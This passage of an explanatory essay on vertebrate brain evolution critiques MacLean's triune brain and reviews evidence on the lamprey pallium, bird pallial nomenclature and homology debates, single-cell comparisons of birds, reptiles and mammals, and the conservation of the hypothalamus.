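The amygdala is harder to trace. Suryanarayana and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet identified one in lampreys, although anatomists had proposed counterparts in zebrafish. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, published the following year, reported a region of the lamprey brain whose cells express two genes that mark the extended amygdala in mice, but two genes are limited evidence. The atlas also ruled out a likely counterpart of the hippocampus. Anatomists had labelled one region of the lamprey brain the medial pallium, the sector that forms the hippocampus in mammals, but its cells express genes typical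 of a region near the thalamus and lack the usual markers of the pallium. So the limbic system did not arise as a single unit in either the earliest vertebrates or early mammals.

The limbic system may not be a single unit at all. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear and the amygdala, said in a 1996 *New York Times* article that every student learns about the limbic system but that it is "no longer a valid concept". It is hard to decide which structures belong to it. MacLean included whatever connects directly to the limbic cortex, but the brain has so many connections that this rule sets no clear boundary. The hippocampus, where his theory began, turned out to be more important for memory than for emotion. MacLean also divided the limbic system into three regions with different functions, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a single unit for emotion.

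MacLean was still defending the concept when the article appeared. He replied that anatomists like LeDoux "think only about fear and rage" and forget love. His criticism of the research was fair, because a circuit for fear doesn't explain emotion in general. But he didn't explain in his reply what holds the system together. Love of offspring is also a poor candidate for a trait that first appeared in mammals, because birds feed and guard their young, and crocodile mothers carry their hatchlings to the water.

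### The pallium of lampreys

For most of the twentieth century, anatomists believed that the pallium of fishes and amphibians dealt mainly or entirely with smell. If that were true, the neocortex, with its areas for sight, touch and movement, would seem new. The Stockholm group tested this belief with three sets of experiments in lampreys.

In the first study, *The lamprey pallium provides a blueprint of the mammalian motor projections* (2015), Ocaña, Suryanarayana and colleagues stimulated the lateral pallium with electric current, which produced well-defined movements of the eyes, mouth and body, and swimming. They then traced the fibres leaving this region to the basal ganglia, the tectum, other parts of the midbrain and the front end of the spinal cord. The output cells of the mammalian neocortex have the same targets.

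The group next examined the tissue of the pallium. In his doctoral thesis, *On the evolutionary origin of the vertebrate cortex*, Suryanarayana (2019) describes three layers and a mixture of excitatory and inhibitory cells close to that of the mammalian cortex. About 22 per cent of the cells use GABA. The researchers injected a tracer into the pallium on one side and found cells on the other side that link the two hemispheres. They also found cells that receive input directly from the thalamus and cells that send output to the brainstem. The mammalian neocortex has all three kinds.

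Finally, the group found that the lamprey pallium, like the mammalian cortex, has a distinct visual area that receives signals through the thalamus and contains a map of the visual field. An adjacent area receives touch signals, also through the thalamus, and has separate zones for the head and the body.

Suryanarayana concludes that the basic design of the forebrain, including the cortex, already existed when the first vertebrates evolved. The facts about living lampreys are fairly solid, but this inference from them is less certain because some of the similarities could be convergent. Something similar has happened at least once, when modern bony fishes evolved a new sensory route to the pallium. In these fishes, an extra relay carries signals from the tectum to the pallium, and its cells may have a different embryonic origin from those of the thalamus.

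The three layers are weaker evidence than they seem. Reptiles also have a three-layered cortex, but Suryanarayana and colleagues say it has not yet been established whether other fishes and amphibians do. If they don't, either several lines lost the layers or lampreys and reptiles acquired them separately. The region's place in the pallium is also somewhat uncertain. The thesis calls it lateral pallium, while the group's 2022 review assigns it to the dorsal pallium, the source of the mammalian neocortex. This is a significant change for anatomists who rely mainly on position.

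Another complication comes from young lampreys. *Unravelling the functional development of vertebrate pathways controlling gaze* reports that stimulating the pallial visual area did not move the eyes of larvae or of animals during and just after metamorphosis. Stimulating the tectum, or the pretectum beside it, moved the eyes of larvae only 10 centimetres long. The pallium's influence on the eyes must therefore develop late, and a young lamprey can manage without it.

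The cell atlas is the most useful independent check. According to it, excitatory cells in the disputed region are probably homologous to those of the mammalian cortex. They express genes associated with input, output and linking cells, but in a different pattern than in mammals. This is decent evidence that lampreys and mammals inherited a shared set of cell types, but little evidence about whether they inherited the maps.

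The triune brain fails whether the sensory maps and motor area in the lamprey pallium share an origin with those in mammals or evolved separately. Even if they evolved separately, lampreys, which have no mammalian ancestors, have a pallium that receives sight and touch and can move the body. Only mammals have a six-layered neocortex, but it grows from the pallium, which all vertebrates have. Whether birds and reptiles have a closer counterpart to the neocortex is a separate dispute.

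### Old parts that changed

The lamprey results could be read as support for another of MacLean's ideas, that humans carry an ancient brain inside the modern one, because they suggest that the basal ganglia have hardly changed in some 500 million years. Suryanarayana and colleagues encourage this reading when they call the organisation of lamprey and mammalian motor systems "virtually identical".

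They mean the general plan, and their review lists many differences. The mouse thalamus has more than 30 nuclei, whereas anatomists can't separate any in the lamprey thalamus. Rodents have cells in the outer pallidum that project heavily back to the striatum and can stop a running mouse, and nobody knows whether lampreys have them. Even the mammalian brainstem, which popular accounts treat as a crocodile's, has a network for chewing, something other vertebrates hardly do.

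Grillner and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia are a set of modules, each with its own direct and indirect pathway and each controlling one type of movement. A lamprey would need only a few, for swimming, turning, feeding and moving its eyes. As new behaviour evolved, the number of modules would have grown while the circuit inside each stayed much the same. The idea is plausible, but they infer the number of modules from the range of behaviour and have not counted any. The human striatum also receives much of its input from the neocortex, so it doesn't do the same job in a person as in a lizard.

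### Emotion and reason

In the popular model, emotion arises below the cortex, and the cortex controls it. In her notes, Barrett calls it a mistake to think that the cerebral cortex has nothing to do with emotion or with regulating the body. MacLean did not quite make that mistake, since his limbic system included cortex, but he still assigned thinking and feeling to separate layers.

The basal ganglia and habenula do not fit the division between emotion and judgement. An animal that learns from experience has to register whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and it would be odd to call this only emotion or only judgement. Stephenson-Jones, Kardamakis and colleagues found that lampreys have separate circuits for choosing an action and for evaluating it (*Independent circuits in the basal ganglia for the evaluation and selection*, 2013). The evaluating circuit acts through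 the lateral habenula, which controls the dopamine cells. Stephenson-Jones, Floros and colleagues had already reported that the habenula's control of dopamine and serotonin is shared across vertebrates (*Evolutionary conservation of the habenular nuclei and their circuitry*, 2011).

In mammals, pathways also run in loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. Anatomists have described loops for emotion, movement and thought. The loops show that the layers are wired together rather than separate, but other evidence is needed to show where a feeling or a decision comes from, because, as Grillner and colleagues point out, nobody is sure what the loops do. Surgeons sometimes relieve tremor in Parkinson's disease by destroying the pallidum or its relay in the thalamus on one side of the brain. Reports of these operations mention no emotional or cognitive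 symptoms, though the undamaged side may compensate.

Cesario and colleagues think the triune brain survives partly because people sometimes feel impulses that conflict with their better judgement. The idea also echoes Plato and Freud, as Sagan had noticed, and it fits into one paragraph of a textbook. As an alternative, Cesario and colleagues point to life-history theory, which describes how all organisms make trade-offs that affect their reproduction. On this view, a person torn between eating now and saving food for later faces a problem that other animals face too, and the conflict doesn't require an old brain and a new one.

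### What the defenders kept

MacLean has had serious defenders. Jaak Panksepp, who studied the circuits of emotion in animals, valued the model as a simplified guide to the mammalian brain. Gerald Cory and Russell Gardner edited a volume on MacLean's work in 2002. Cory accepted part of the anatomists' case and proposed renaming the reptilian complex the "ancient amniote complex" or even the "early vertebrate complex". The new names are more accurate, but accepting them means abandoning MacLean's central idea, because if the basal ganglia and the pallium both date from the early vertebrates, the brain did not evolve as a sequence of layers. LeDoux has written that MacLean and Edinger did remarkable work with what was known in their day and inspired a great deal of research.

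Some teachers keep the model for practical reasons. Education Today's *Deepening Understandings of Our Stress-Responses* acknowledges the criticism by Cesario and colleagues and warns against taking the model literally, but argues that it helps teachers respond to pupils with empathy and helps even young children describe how they react to stress. That may well be true, but children don't need the idea of a reptilian brain to learn that fear makes it hard to think. Cesario and colleagues are also tentative about the model's harm to psychology, saying only that it "may have impeded progress".

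Two of MacLean's weaker claims hold up. One is that control of behaviour is layered, in the sense that lower circuits can do a good deal without higher ones. Grillner and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which cats that had lacked a neocortex since infancy still searched for food and ate it, much as MacLean's hamsters kept their normal routines. Both results show layers of control, but not the order in which the parts evolved. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (2024) describes the motor cortex and basal ganglia as jointly determining which action an animal takes, so control doesn't simply run from higher levels to lower ones.

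The other part of the triune model that holds up is the growth of the neocortex, which did become enormous in some mammals. Suryanarayana and colleagues report a large increase between mice and humans in the number of cortical columns, the vertical groups of cells that run through the cortex's layers. The upper layers expanded especially in primates. Size is a poor guide to importance, though, and Science News' *When evaluating textbook dogmas about the brain, keep an open mind* questions treating the cortex as the pinnacle of evolution because it takes up so much of the brain. In humans, the cortex accounts for about four fifths of the brain's mass but only about a fifth of its nerve cells. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which MacLean did not include in any of his three brains.

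## Do birds and reptiles have a counterpart of the mammalian cortex?

MacLean attributed most of what reptiles and birds do to the basal ganglia because he believed these animals had only a small, primitive cortex. Birds have nothing that looks like a six-layered neocortex. Their telencephalon consists mostly of solid masses of cells. Until 2004, the standard names of nearly all these masses ended in "striatum", as if they belonged to the basal ganglia, which seemed to support MacLean's view.

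### How the bird brain got its old names

Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce (2005), in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution*, trace the names to Edinger, who thought that the telencephalon had evolved in stages, with new parts added on top of old ones. In the scheme that he and the Dutch anatomist Cornelius Ariëns Kappers developed, fishes had a palaeostriatum, amphibians added an archistriatum, reptiles a neostriatum and birds a hyperstriatum. Only mammals had a neocortex. Anatomists also believed that the basal ganglia controlled instinct and that flexible, learned behaviour required a neocortex, so on this view even elaborate behaviour in birds had to be instinctive.

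Anatomists understandably took most of a bird's telencephalon for basal ganglia. In mammals, the cortex has layers, while the basal ganglia are solid masses beneath a fluid-filled space, the lateral ventricle. Most of a bird's telencephalon also consists of solid masses beneath the ventricle, and stains that showed only cells and fibres gave anatomists little else to go on.

Better methods became available in the 1960s, including the two that MacLean relied on, which show where the enzyme cholinesterase and the endings of dopamine fibres are located. In birds, both are concentrated in one region low in the telencephalon. If both mark the striatum, the much larger masses above that region are not part of it.

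Harvey Karten, an American neuroscientist, destroyed small relay stations in the thalamus of pigeons and then stained the degenerating fibres to see where they ended. His work and that of others showed that the so-called neostriatum and hyperstriatum receive visual, auditory and touch signals from the thalamus, as the mammalian neocortex does. The archistriatum sends fibres down towards the motor cells of the brainstem and spinal cord, much as the motor cortex does.

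Gene activity in embryos later supported the same conclusion. In both birds and mammals, the genes *DLX1* and *DLX2* are active in the developing subpallium, while *EMX1*, *PAX6* and *TBR1* are active in the pallium. The bird's neostriatum and hyperstriatum express the pallial genes. Jarvis and colleagues estimate from brain sections of pigeons and zebra finches that the pallium makes up about 75 per cent of an adult bird's telencephalon, a share similar to that in mammals.

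Karten had already published some of this evidence when MacLean settled on the basal ganglia as the reptilian brain. The old names did much to slow the spread of the evidence. Karten himself used them in the pigeon brain atlas he published with William Hodos in 1967. They suspected the names were wrong but thought them too well established to replace, and later atlases of other birds copied the names from theirs.

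### The new names

Specialists in bird brains replaced the names at a forum at Duke University in July 2002. Reiner, Perkel and colleagues (2004) set out the changes and the evidence for each in *Revised Nomenclature for Avian Telencephalon and Some Related Brainstem Nuclei*. Anton Reiner, the first author, had also reviewed MacLean's book.

| Old name | New name | Division of the telencephalon |
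|---|---|---|
| Upper hyperstriatum | Hyperpallium | Pallium, above the DVR |
| Lower hyperstriatum | Mesopallium | Pallium, part of the DVR |
| Neostriatum | Nidopallium | Pallium, part of the DVR |
| Archistriatum (most of it) | Arcopallium | Pallium, part of the DVR |
| Palaeostriatum augmentatum and lobus parolfactorius | Lateral and medial striatum | Subpallium |
| Palaeostriatum primitivum | Globus pallidus | Subpallium |

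The DVR is the dorsal ventricular ridge, which Greenberg and MacLean damaged in some of their lizards. The hyperpallium lies above it, roughly where mammals have neocortex.

The forum chose the name "nidopallium", or nest pallium, partly so that researchers could keep the abbreviation N. It also dropped the prefixes that ranked parts of the brain by supposed age. Edinger and Ariëns Kappers had used *palaeo-* for the oldest parts and *archi-* for somewhat younger ones, the reverse of the Greek.

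By using "pallium" in a region's new name, the forum placed that region in the same broad division as the neocortex, hippocampus and olfactory cortex. It did not match the nidopallium or any other part of the DVR to a particular part of a mammal's brain, because its members thought the evidence too weak. Toru Shimizu, who took part, calls the bird pallium "equivalent" to mammalian counterparts such as the neocortex (Shimizu, in *Why Can Birds Be So Smart?*). "Equivalent" could mean that birds and mammals inherited the same structure, or that different structures came to do the same work, and anatomists have argued over which is true since the 1960s.

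### Two accounts of the dorsal ventricular ridge

Karten thought the similarities were inherited. In the mammalian neocortex, cells in layer 4 receive signals from the thalamus, cells in layers 2 and 3 pass them on within the cortex, and cells in layers 5 and 6 send output to other parts of the brain. A pigeon's DVR has a similar sequence. Signals from the thalamus arrive in separate patches of the nidopallium for hearing, sight and touch, pass through the surrounding nidopallium, and leave through the arcopallium. Karten proposed that the cells at these three stages are the same three kinds as in mammals. He thought the common ancestor of birds and mammals had them in separate clusters, and the mammal line later rearranged them into layers.

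Georg Striedter and Luis Puelles instead compared brain parts by their position in the embryo. The pallium develops as a series of strips. In the simplest scheme, the medial strip forms the hippocampus, the dorsal strip forms the neocortex, and the lateral and ventral strips form the claustrum, olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. The DVR grows from the lateral and ventral strips. Judged by position, its mammalian counterparts are the claustrum and amygdala, and its neocortex-like wiring evolved independently.

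| | Karten | Striedter and Puelles |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Each part of the DVR shares its distinctive genes with one layer of neocortex | The DVR shares its distinctive genes with the claustrum, amygdala and olfactory cortex |
| Position | Matching cells may lie in different strips | Matching parts grow from the same strip |
| Connections | Similar because both lines inherited them | Similar because they evolved twice |

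Both accounts allow for the connections that Karten traced, so tracing more of them in adult birds cannot decide between the two, but evidence from genes and embryos can.

Both accounts had a weakness by 2005. Karten's requires an ancestor whose pallium was made of clusters, and living reptiles cannot serve as a model for that ancestor. Puelles had relied heavily on the gene *EMX1*, which is inactive in the bird's nidopallium. Early studies suggested that it was also inactive in one part of the mammalian amygdala, so the two regions seemed to match. But when researchers later tracked the descendants of cells in which the gene had been active, they found many of them in that part of the amygdala.

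### Testing a few genes

Jennifer Dugas-Ford, Joanna Rowell and Clifton Ragsdale tested Karten's idea in *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex* (2012). They picked genes that mark layer 4 or layer 5 in both rodents and carnivores, and looked for cells that express them in birds and turtles. In birds, the layer 4 genes were active in regions that receive signals from the thalamus, and the layer 5 genes in regions that send output. In turtles, the two sets of genes were active in different areas of the cortex. The researchers concluded that the common ancestor of amniotes had both cell types, which came to be arranged in clusters in birds, areas in turtles and layers in mammals.

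The result is elegant, but it depends on the genes chosen, since most of the deep-layer genes in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* did not fit the wiring. A more basic problem is that cells that receive the same kind of signal might need the same ion channel whatever their ancestry. *EAG2*, one of the genes that the bird's input regions share with layer 4, encodes a potassium channel that helps shape a nerve cell's electrical signals.

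The expression of some genes also depends on what the animal has been doing. Puelles used *NR4A2* to argue that part of the mesopallium corresponds to the mammalian claustrum, while another group had used it to link the neocortex with the hyperpallium. *Controlling for activity‐dependent genes and behavioral states is critical* (2021) objects that nerve cells switch *NR4A2* on when they are active. Maps of its expression could therefore differ between a bird that has just been singing and one that has been sitting in the dark.

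### Testing thousands of genes

Single-cell methods helped with the first of these problems because they measure enough genes to distinguish a cell's transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off, from its working parts, such as channels and receptors. Transcription factors establish a cell's type, so they are probably a better guide to ancestry than the working parts, although evolution can reuse them too.

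In *Cellular transcriptomics reveals evolutionary identities of songbird vocal circuits* (2021), Bradley Colquitt and colleagues sampled two regions that finches use to sing, one in the nidopallium and one in the arcopallium. The excitatory cells closely resembled neurons that send output from the mammalian neocortex in their overall gene activity, but their regulatory genes made them a closer match to cells of the ventral pallium. This is roughly what one would expect if cells with a different origin had evolved the same function, and it is hard to reconcile with Karten's account. However, the study covered only the song system, a specialised part of a songbird's brain.

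Maria Antonietta Tosches and colleagues studied a turtle and a bearded dragon in *Evolution of pallium, hippocampus, and cortical cell types revealed by single-cell transcriptomics in reptiles* (2018). A reptile's three-layered dorsal cortex lies where the neocortex lies in mammals, so it ought to be the easiest region to match. But its excitatory cells did not correspond to single neocortical layers, because they combined genes that mammals use in separate upper and deep layers. Tosches and her colleagues inferred that new cell types evolved in the mammalian lineage as older genetic programs were split up and recombined.

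Comparing reptiles with mammals can't show which of the two changed, so Jamie Woych and colleagues added an amphibian, the Iberian ribbed newt, in *Cell-type profiling in salamanders identifies innovations in vertebrate forebrain evolution* (2022). Some of the newt's cells matched cells in the reptilian DVR, so parts of the DVR probably evolved before the first amniotes. They found no sign of neocortical cell types in the newt's dorsal pallium, where the cells were more like those of the entorhinal cortex and subiculum, two regions next to the mammalian hippocampus. The simplest conclusion is that neocortical cell types arose on the mammal line. But many biologists think that salamander brains became simpler over time, so the newt's ancestors could have had these cell types and lost them.

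### The whole chicken pallium

Until recently no one had surveyed an entire bird pallium cell by cell. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, did this for the chicken using 91,829 cell nuclei, leaving out only the olfactory bulb. They mapped the cell types onto brain sections and compared them with their own samples from the green anole lizard and with new and published data from mice. They ran the comparison in three ways to avoid relying on any one method. The 2024 paper was a preprint, and *Science* published the final version in February 2025 alongside two related papers.

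The answer depends on the part of the pallium. One type of excitatory cell at the inner edge of the chicken's pallium matches cells in the dentate gyrus of the mouse hippocampus, and its neighbour matches cells in a hippocampal field called CA3. Both types have counterparts in the lizard and lie in the expected order. This is among the strongest evidence for homology in the pallium, because gene expression and position agree across all three lines of amniotes.

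The arcopallium is harder to interpret. One type of cell found only there resembles amygdala cells in both the mouse and the lizard, as Striedter and Puelles would predict. But it also resembles layer 5 output cells of the mouse neocortex, as Karten would predict. The two resemblances are compatible if the cell shares its ancestry with amygdala cells and its function with layer 5 cells. The gene comparison alone cannot rule out the reverse, but the arcopallium's position in the embryo favours shared ancestry with the amygdala.

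Zaremba and colleagues found that cells in part of the mesopallium resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex, a result neither side had expected. They called this a previously unknown homology. In Karten's scheme, the counterpart of the deep layers was the arcopallium. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found a similar match in one of the companion papers, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025). They studied enhancers, the stretches of DNA to which transcription factors bind. They trained deep-learning models to recognise patterns in the enhancers active in each cell type, then compared these patterns between chickens and mammals. Among the bird's excitatory cells, those of the mesopallium were the most similar to deep-layer neurons.

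The two groups used different kinds of evidence, so this match deserves to be taken seriously. It may also be compatible with the view of Puelles, who pairs part of the mesopallium with the claustrum. In mammals, claustrum cells and cells at the bottom of the cortex express some of the same genes, including *NR4A2*, so a cell that resembles one may well resemble the other.

Zaremba and colleagues describe the hyperpallium as specific to birds, which is surprising because it grows from the dorsal pallium and both camps had compared it with the neocortex. Its cells become more like those of the nidopallium late in development, even though the two regions grow from different strips. Since cells of different origin can end up with similar gene activity within one chicken brain, a similarity between an adult bird and an adult mammal is weak evidence that they inherited the cells from the same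 ancestor. One sparse cell type near the hippocampus plausibly matches cells in the mammalian subiculum, one of the regions that the newt's dorsal pallium resembled. The dorsal pallium of early land vertebrates may have resembled the borders of the hippocampus more than the neocortex, but two partial matches are weak evidence for this.

### Where and when the cells arise

Adult cells in different species can evolve similarities independently, so for the third of the *Science* papers, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied embryos. They compared chicks, geckos and mice, marking cells as they formed to work out when the neurons at each stage of a sensory circuit arise. Neurons with the same place in the circuit formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo in the three species. The genetic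 paths that excitatory cells follow as they mature also diverged early.

This is strong evidence against the simple version of Karten's account, in which each stage of the circuit has a direct counterpart. It does not exclude every version, because evolution can shift the timing of development without replacing the structure, and cells can migrate. The University of the Basque Country's press release was bolder. Its title, *birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, covers the entire brain, but the experiments were about sensory circuits in the pallium. Birds and mammals did not independently evolve a striatum or a hippocampus.

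Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, stained the brains of red-eared slider turtles and Madagascar ground geckos for proteins that mark regions of the pallium. In both animals, the dorsal cortex has two main populations of cells, one rich in the protein Satb1 and the other in Satb2. In the turtle, the first lies mostly in front of the second. In the gecko, the two are stacked in layers. If what seem to be the same populations can be arranged so differently in two reptiles, Karten's idea that clusters became layers is at least anatomically reasonable, even if he was wrong about which cells made that change.

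The DVR itself looks much the same in the two species. Its front part contains both Satb1 and a second protein, Ctip2, and its rear part contains mainly Ctip2. Jiménez and colleagues consider such features consistent with a DVR in the last common ancestor of all amniotes, but turtles and geckos alone cannot establish that. Turtles are more closely related to birds than to geckos, so a feature that turtles and geckos share probably dates from the ancestor of living reptiles and birds, which lived after the mammal line had split off. Evidence from the newt is needed to trace any of these features further back.

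The team also searched turtle embryos for dividing cells that express the gene *eomes* and add many neurons to the growing mammalian cortex. They found none, although failing to detect a cell is weaker evidence than finding one. A larger supply of these cells may have helped mammals evolve a thick neocortex.

In *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, He, Streelman and Qiu (2026) tried a broader comparison, using 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven species ranging from lamprey to human. Comparing such distantly related animals gene by gene is difficult because genes have duplicated and been lost over 500 million years, so a single lamprey gene may correspond to several human ones. The researchers therefore grouped related genes into 5,419 sets and compared the average activity of each set.

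In their analysis, cells of the bird's nidopallium and hyperpallium grouped together and lay close to cells of the reptilian DVR, while mesopallial cells were more distinct. That agrees with the chicken atlas. But this preprint reuses published data, so it shows that the pattern still appears under a different method of analysis but doesn't test it in new animals. Averaging related genes can also hide differences between them, since two genes in a set may have evolved different functions.

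### Why inhibitory neurons changed less

In almost all of these studies, the inhibitory neurons of the pallium were much easier to match across species than the excitatory ones. Zaremba and colleagues found a clear mouse counterpart for nearly every inhibitory type in the chicken. Tosches and colleagues found the main mammalian classes of inhibitory neurons in turtles and lizards, and He and colleagues found that inhibitory cells from different species group by type more than by species.

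The likely reason is where the neurons originate. Most inhibitory neurons of the pallium arise in three swellings of the subpallium and then migrate to the pallium. The subpallium has changed relatively little in vertebrate evolution, according to *Pallial patterning and the origin of the isocortex* (2015), and its striatum and pallidum are recognisable even in lampreys. Excitatory neurons arise within the pallium, from the strips that expanded so differently in birds and mammals. The neurons' functions may matter too. Many inhibitory neurons connect only to nearby cells and can do much the same thing in a layer or a cluster, whereas many excitatory neurons send fibres over long distances and depend more on the layout of the whole pallium.

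Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the exceptions fit it fairly well. The excitatory cells of the hippocampus have changed little, so being excitatory can't be what makes a cell type prone to change. In each lineage, the cells that changed most are the excitatory cells in the regions that grew.

"Conserved" here refers to the types of cell, not their numbers or final locations. Only about 6 per cent of the inhibitory neurons in the chicken's pallium resemble those from the rearmost swelling, which supplies many of these neurons in mammals. Another type is spread throughout the chicken's pallium, but its closest match in the mouse sits in small clusters within the amygdala. Colquitt and colleagues had similarly found that the most common inhibitory class in the song regions of finches is largely missing from the mammalian neocortex.

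### A cortex-like circuit

The bird's excitatory cells are wired much like those of the cortex, which is all the more striking if they have a largely separate history. In the neocortex, many fibres run vertically through the layers and link cells into columns, while others run sideways and link the columns to one another. For *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Martin Stacho and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pigeons and barn owls. They passed polarised light through thin slices of brain to show the direction of the fibres, and used tracers to follow the connections. In the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the DVR, they found columns of connected cells that cross from one cluster to the next and repeat along the tissue. Other fibres run roughly at right angles to the columns and link them with each other and with regions for association and movement.

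The boundaries between clusters therefore work a little like the boundaries between layers. A bird's pallium is more orderly than it looks under an ordinary cell stain, and the usual contrast between a layered mammalian cortex and an unlayered bird pallium is too simple.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, examined one link in this circuit. The E is the entopallium, the patch in the pigeon's nidopallium where visual signals arrive from the thalamus, and the MVL is a region of the mesopallium that helps the bird recognise objects. The researchers injected a virus that spreads from cell to cell in the direction signals travel. It spread from the entopallium to many cells in the mesopallium, but from the mesopallium to few cells in the entopallium. Some mesopallial cells both received input from the entopallium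 and sent fibres back.

Each visual neuron responds to one patch of the visual field. In the mesopallium, these patches were no larger than in the entopallium, but they were more elongated, with an average length-to-width ratio of 2.31 compared with 1.90. The visual cortex of mammals also has a strong forward pathway with feedback, and cells that prefer elongated shapes. But the recordings came from only 40 neurons in two pigeons, so the difference in shape needs to be replicated.

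None of this shows that the circuits have a common origin, as Karten claimed. There may be few efficient ways to wire a brain that has to combine signals from neighbouring points, compare them with other senses and then act on them, so two lineages could have evolved the same one independently. The shared ancestry of the pallium is still relevant. Even lampreys have a pallium that receives input from the thalamus and sends output to motor centres, so birds and mammals probably began with some version of this sequence and elaborated it separately.

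### Neuron counts and clever birds

Crows and parrots can do many things that psychologists once thought only primates could do. New Caledonian crows make tools out of leaves, and scrub-jays change where they hide food if another bird might steal it. Jarvis and colleagues report that even pigeons can memorise up to 725 different visual patterns. These abilities are puzzling because the birds' brains are so small. A raven's brain weighs about as much as a couple of walnuts, far less than a monkey's.

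Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted brain cells in 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei to identify those of neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. Songbirds and parrots have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In crows and parrots, an unusually large share of these neurons is in the pallium. The large-brained species have at least as many neurons there as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

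A high neuron count doesn't explain how the birds think, and Olkowicz and colleagues claim only that the numbers contribute substantially to bird intelligence. Still, the counts remove the main reason for thinking that a bird's brain is too small for intelligence. They also reveal a gap in the genetic evidence. The most complete bird atlas comes from the chicken, which isn't considered as intelligent as the crow, and the songbird study covered only the regions for song. Crows could have cell types or proportions of cells that chickens don't.

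### What birds and mammals inherited

Whether a bird has a cortex depends on whether we compare the whole pallium, its regions or its cell types. Birds and mammals inherited a pallium from a common ancestor, including the forerunners of the hippocampus and olfactory cortex, most types of inhibitory neuron, and probably some of the cells now found in the arcopallium and the amygdala. The resemblance between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex may also be inherited. This is the part of Karten's idea most likely to hold up, although he paired different regions.

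The sensory circuits of the DVR and the neocortex most likely became similar through convergent evolution. The neurons of the two structures arise in different places and at different times, and in the finches the DVR neurons have the regulatory genes of the ventral pallium alongside cortex-like cellular machinery. Striedter's version therefore fits the evidence better than Karten's, but the DVR is not simply an enlarged amygdala, because it has evolved separately for more than 300 million years into a structure that no mammal has.

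All three groups of living mammals (monotremes, marsupials and placentals) have a six-layered cortex, which suggests that it is more than 200 million years old. But crows make tools and plan for possible thieves without one, so complex cognition does not require six layers. It may require something that layers make easy, such as short columns that carry signals from input to output and are connected side by side, because birds appear to have evolved those too. Whether or not columns matter, MacLean was wrong to infer from birds' small cortex that the basal ganglia run their brains, because birds use a pallium that takes up about three quarters of the telencephalon.

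## How far are the hypothalamus and brainstem shared by all vertebrates?

The hypothalamus, tectum and hindbrain are recognisable in every living vertebrate and do similar work in lampreys and in people. Anatomists argue far less about these regions than about which parts of the pallium correspond in birds and mammals. The layout of the regions and many of their main connections are very old, but their cells have kept changing, and so has how strong a stimulus must be to trigger a given behaviour. The evidence therefore only partly supports popular accounts of the reptilian brain, which treat these regions as unchanged by evolution.

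### Hormones and hunger

The hypothalamus contains many small groups of nerve cells that make neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that carry signals. Some neuropeptides act on other nerve cells, and others travel in the blood as hormones. Fishes and mammals share many of these groups. Cells that make hypocretin, also called orexin, help control sleep and waking. Cells that make AgRP or POMC help control how much an animal eats. Cells that make oxytocin, vasopressin or their close relatives affect sexual and aggressive behaviour.

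Similar genes also control how the hypothalamus develops across vertebrates. Anatomists worked out the current map of the embryonic hypothalamus largely from mice. *Conserved Genoarchitecture of the Basal Hypothalamus in Zebrafish Embryos* extends the map to a bony fish, and Santos-Durán, Menuet and colleagues (2015) applied it to a shark in *Prosomeric organization of the hypothalamus in an elasmobranch, the catshark Scyliorhinus canicula*. The lines leading to sharks and mammals separated well over 400 million years ago, so the basic plan is probably at least that old.

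The borders between these regions are less certain. In mammals, the paraventricular nucleus, an important group of hormone-secreting cells, belongs to the hypothalamus. Its proposed counterpart in bony fishes lies in what anatomists have traditionally called the preoptic area. Alié, Devos and colleagues explain in *Developmental evolution of the forebrain in cavefish* that a newer scheme for zebrafish places these cells in a separate unit between the telencephalon and the hypothalamus. The cells could be homologous under either scheme, but a researcher who compared only regions with the same name would miss the match.

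### Similar cells in worms

Some of these cells may be older than vertebrates. *Conserved sensory-neurosecretory cell types in annelid and fish forebrain* (Tessmar-Raible, Raible and colleagues, 2007) compared zebrafish with *Platynereis dumerilii*, a marine annelid worm. Both animals have cells in the developing forebrain that make vasotocin, a relative of vasopressin and oxytocin. These cells also share a small regulatory RNA, miR-7, and the same combination of transcription factors. Zebrafish need one of these factors, *rx3*, to make the hormone. The cells appear to be sensory in both animals, so a single cell could detect a change and release a hormone in response.

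In a very small animal, such a cell can work almost alone because its chemicals diffuse through the body. *Elementary nervous systems* describes how larger animals with a circulation could overcome the limits of diffusion by releasing hormones into the body fluid from cell endings gathered in one place. *Platynereis* larvae already have a centre of this kind. *Synaptic and peptidergic connectome of a neurosecretory center in the annelid brain* reconstructs it from electron microscope images of a three-day-old larva. The reconstruction shows 70 sensory neurons, eight neurons linking the centre with other areas, and very few synapses, so most of the signalling there must be chemical.

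The common ancestor of annelids and vertebrates probably had cells that both sensed and secreted, because such cells in both groups contain related hormones, the same regulatory RNA and several of the same transcription factors. Two lines can separately use the same gene to build similar organs, as the eyes of squid and vertebrates showed, but convergence is a less likely explanation for this whole combination. The similarities don't show that worms have a hypothalamus, or what the rest of the ancestor's brain was like.

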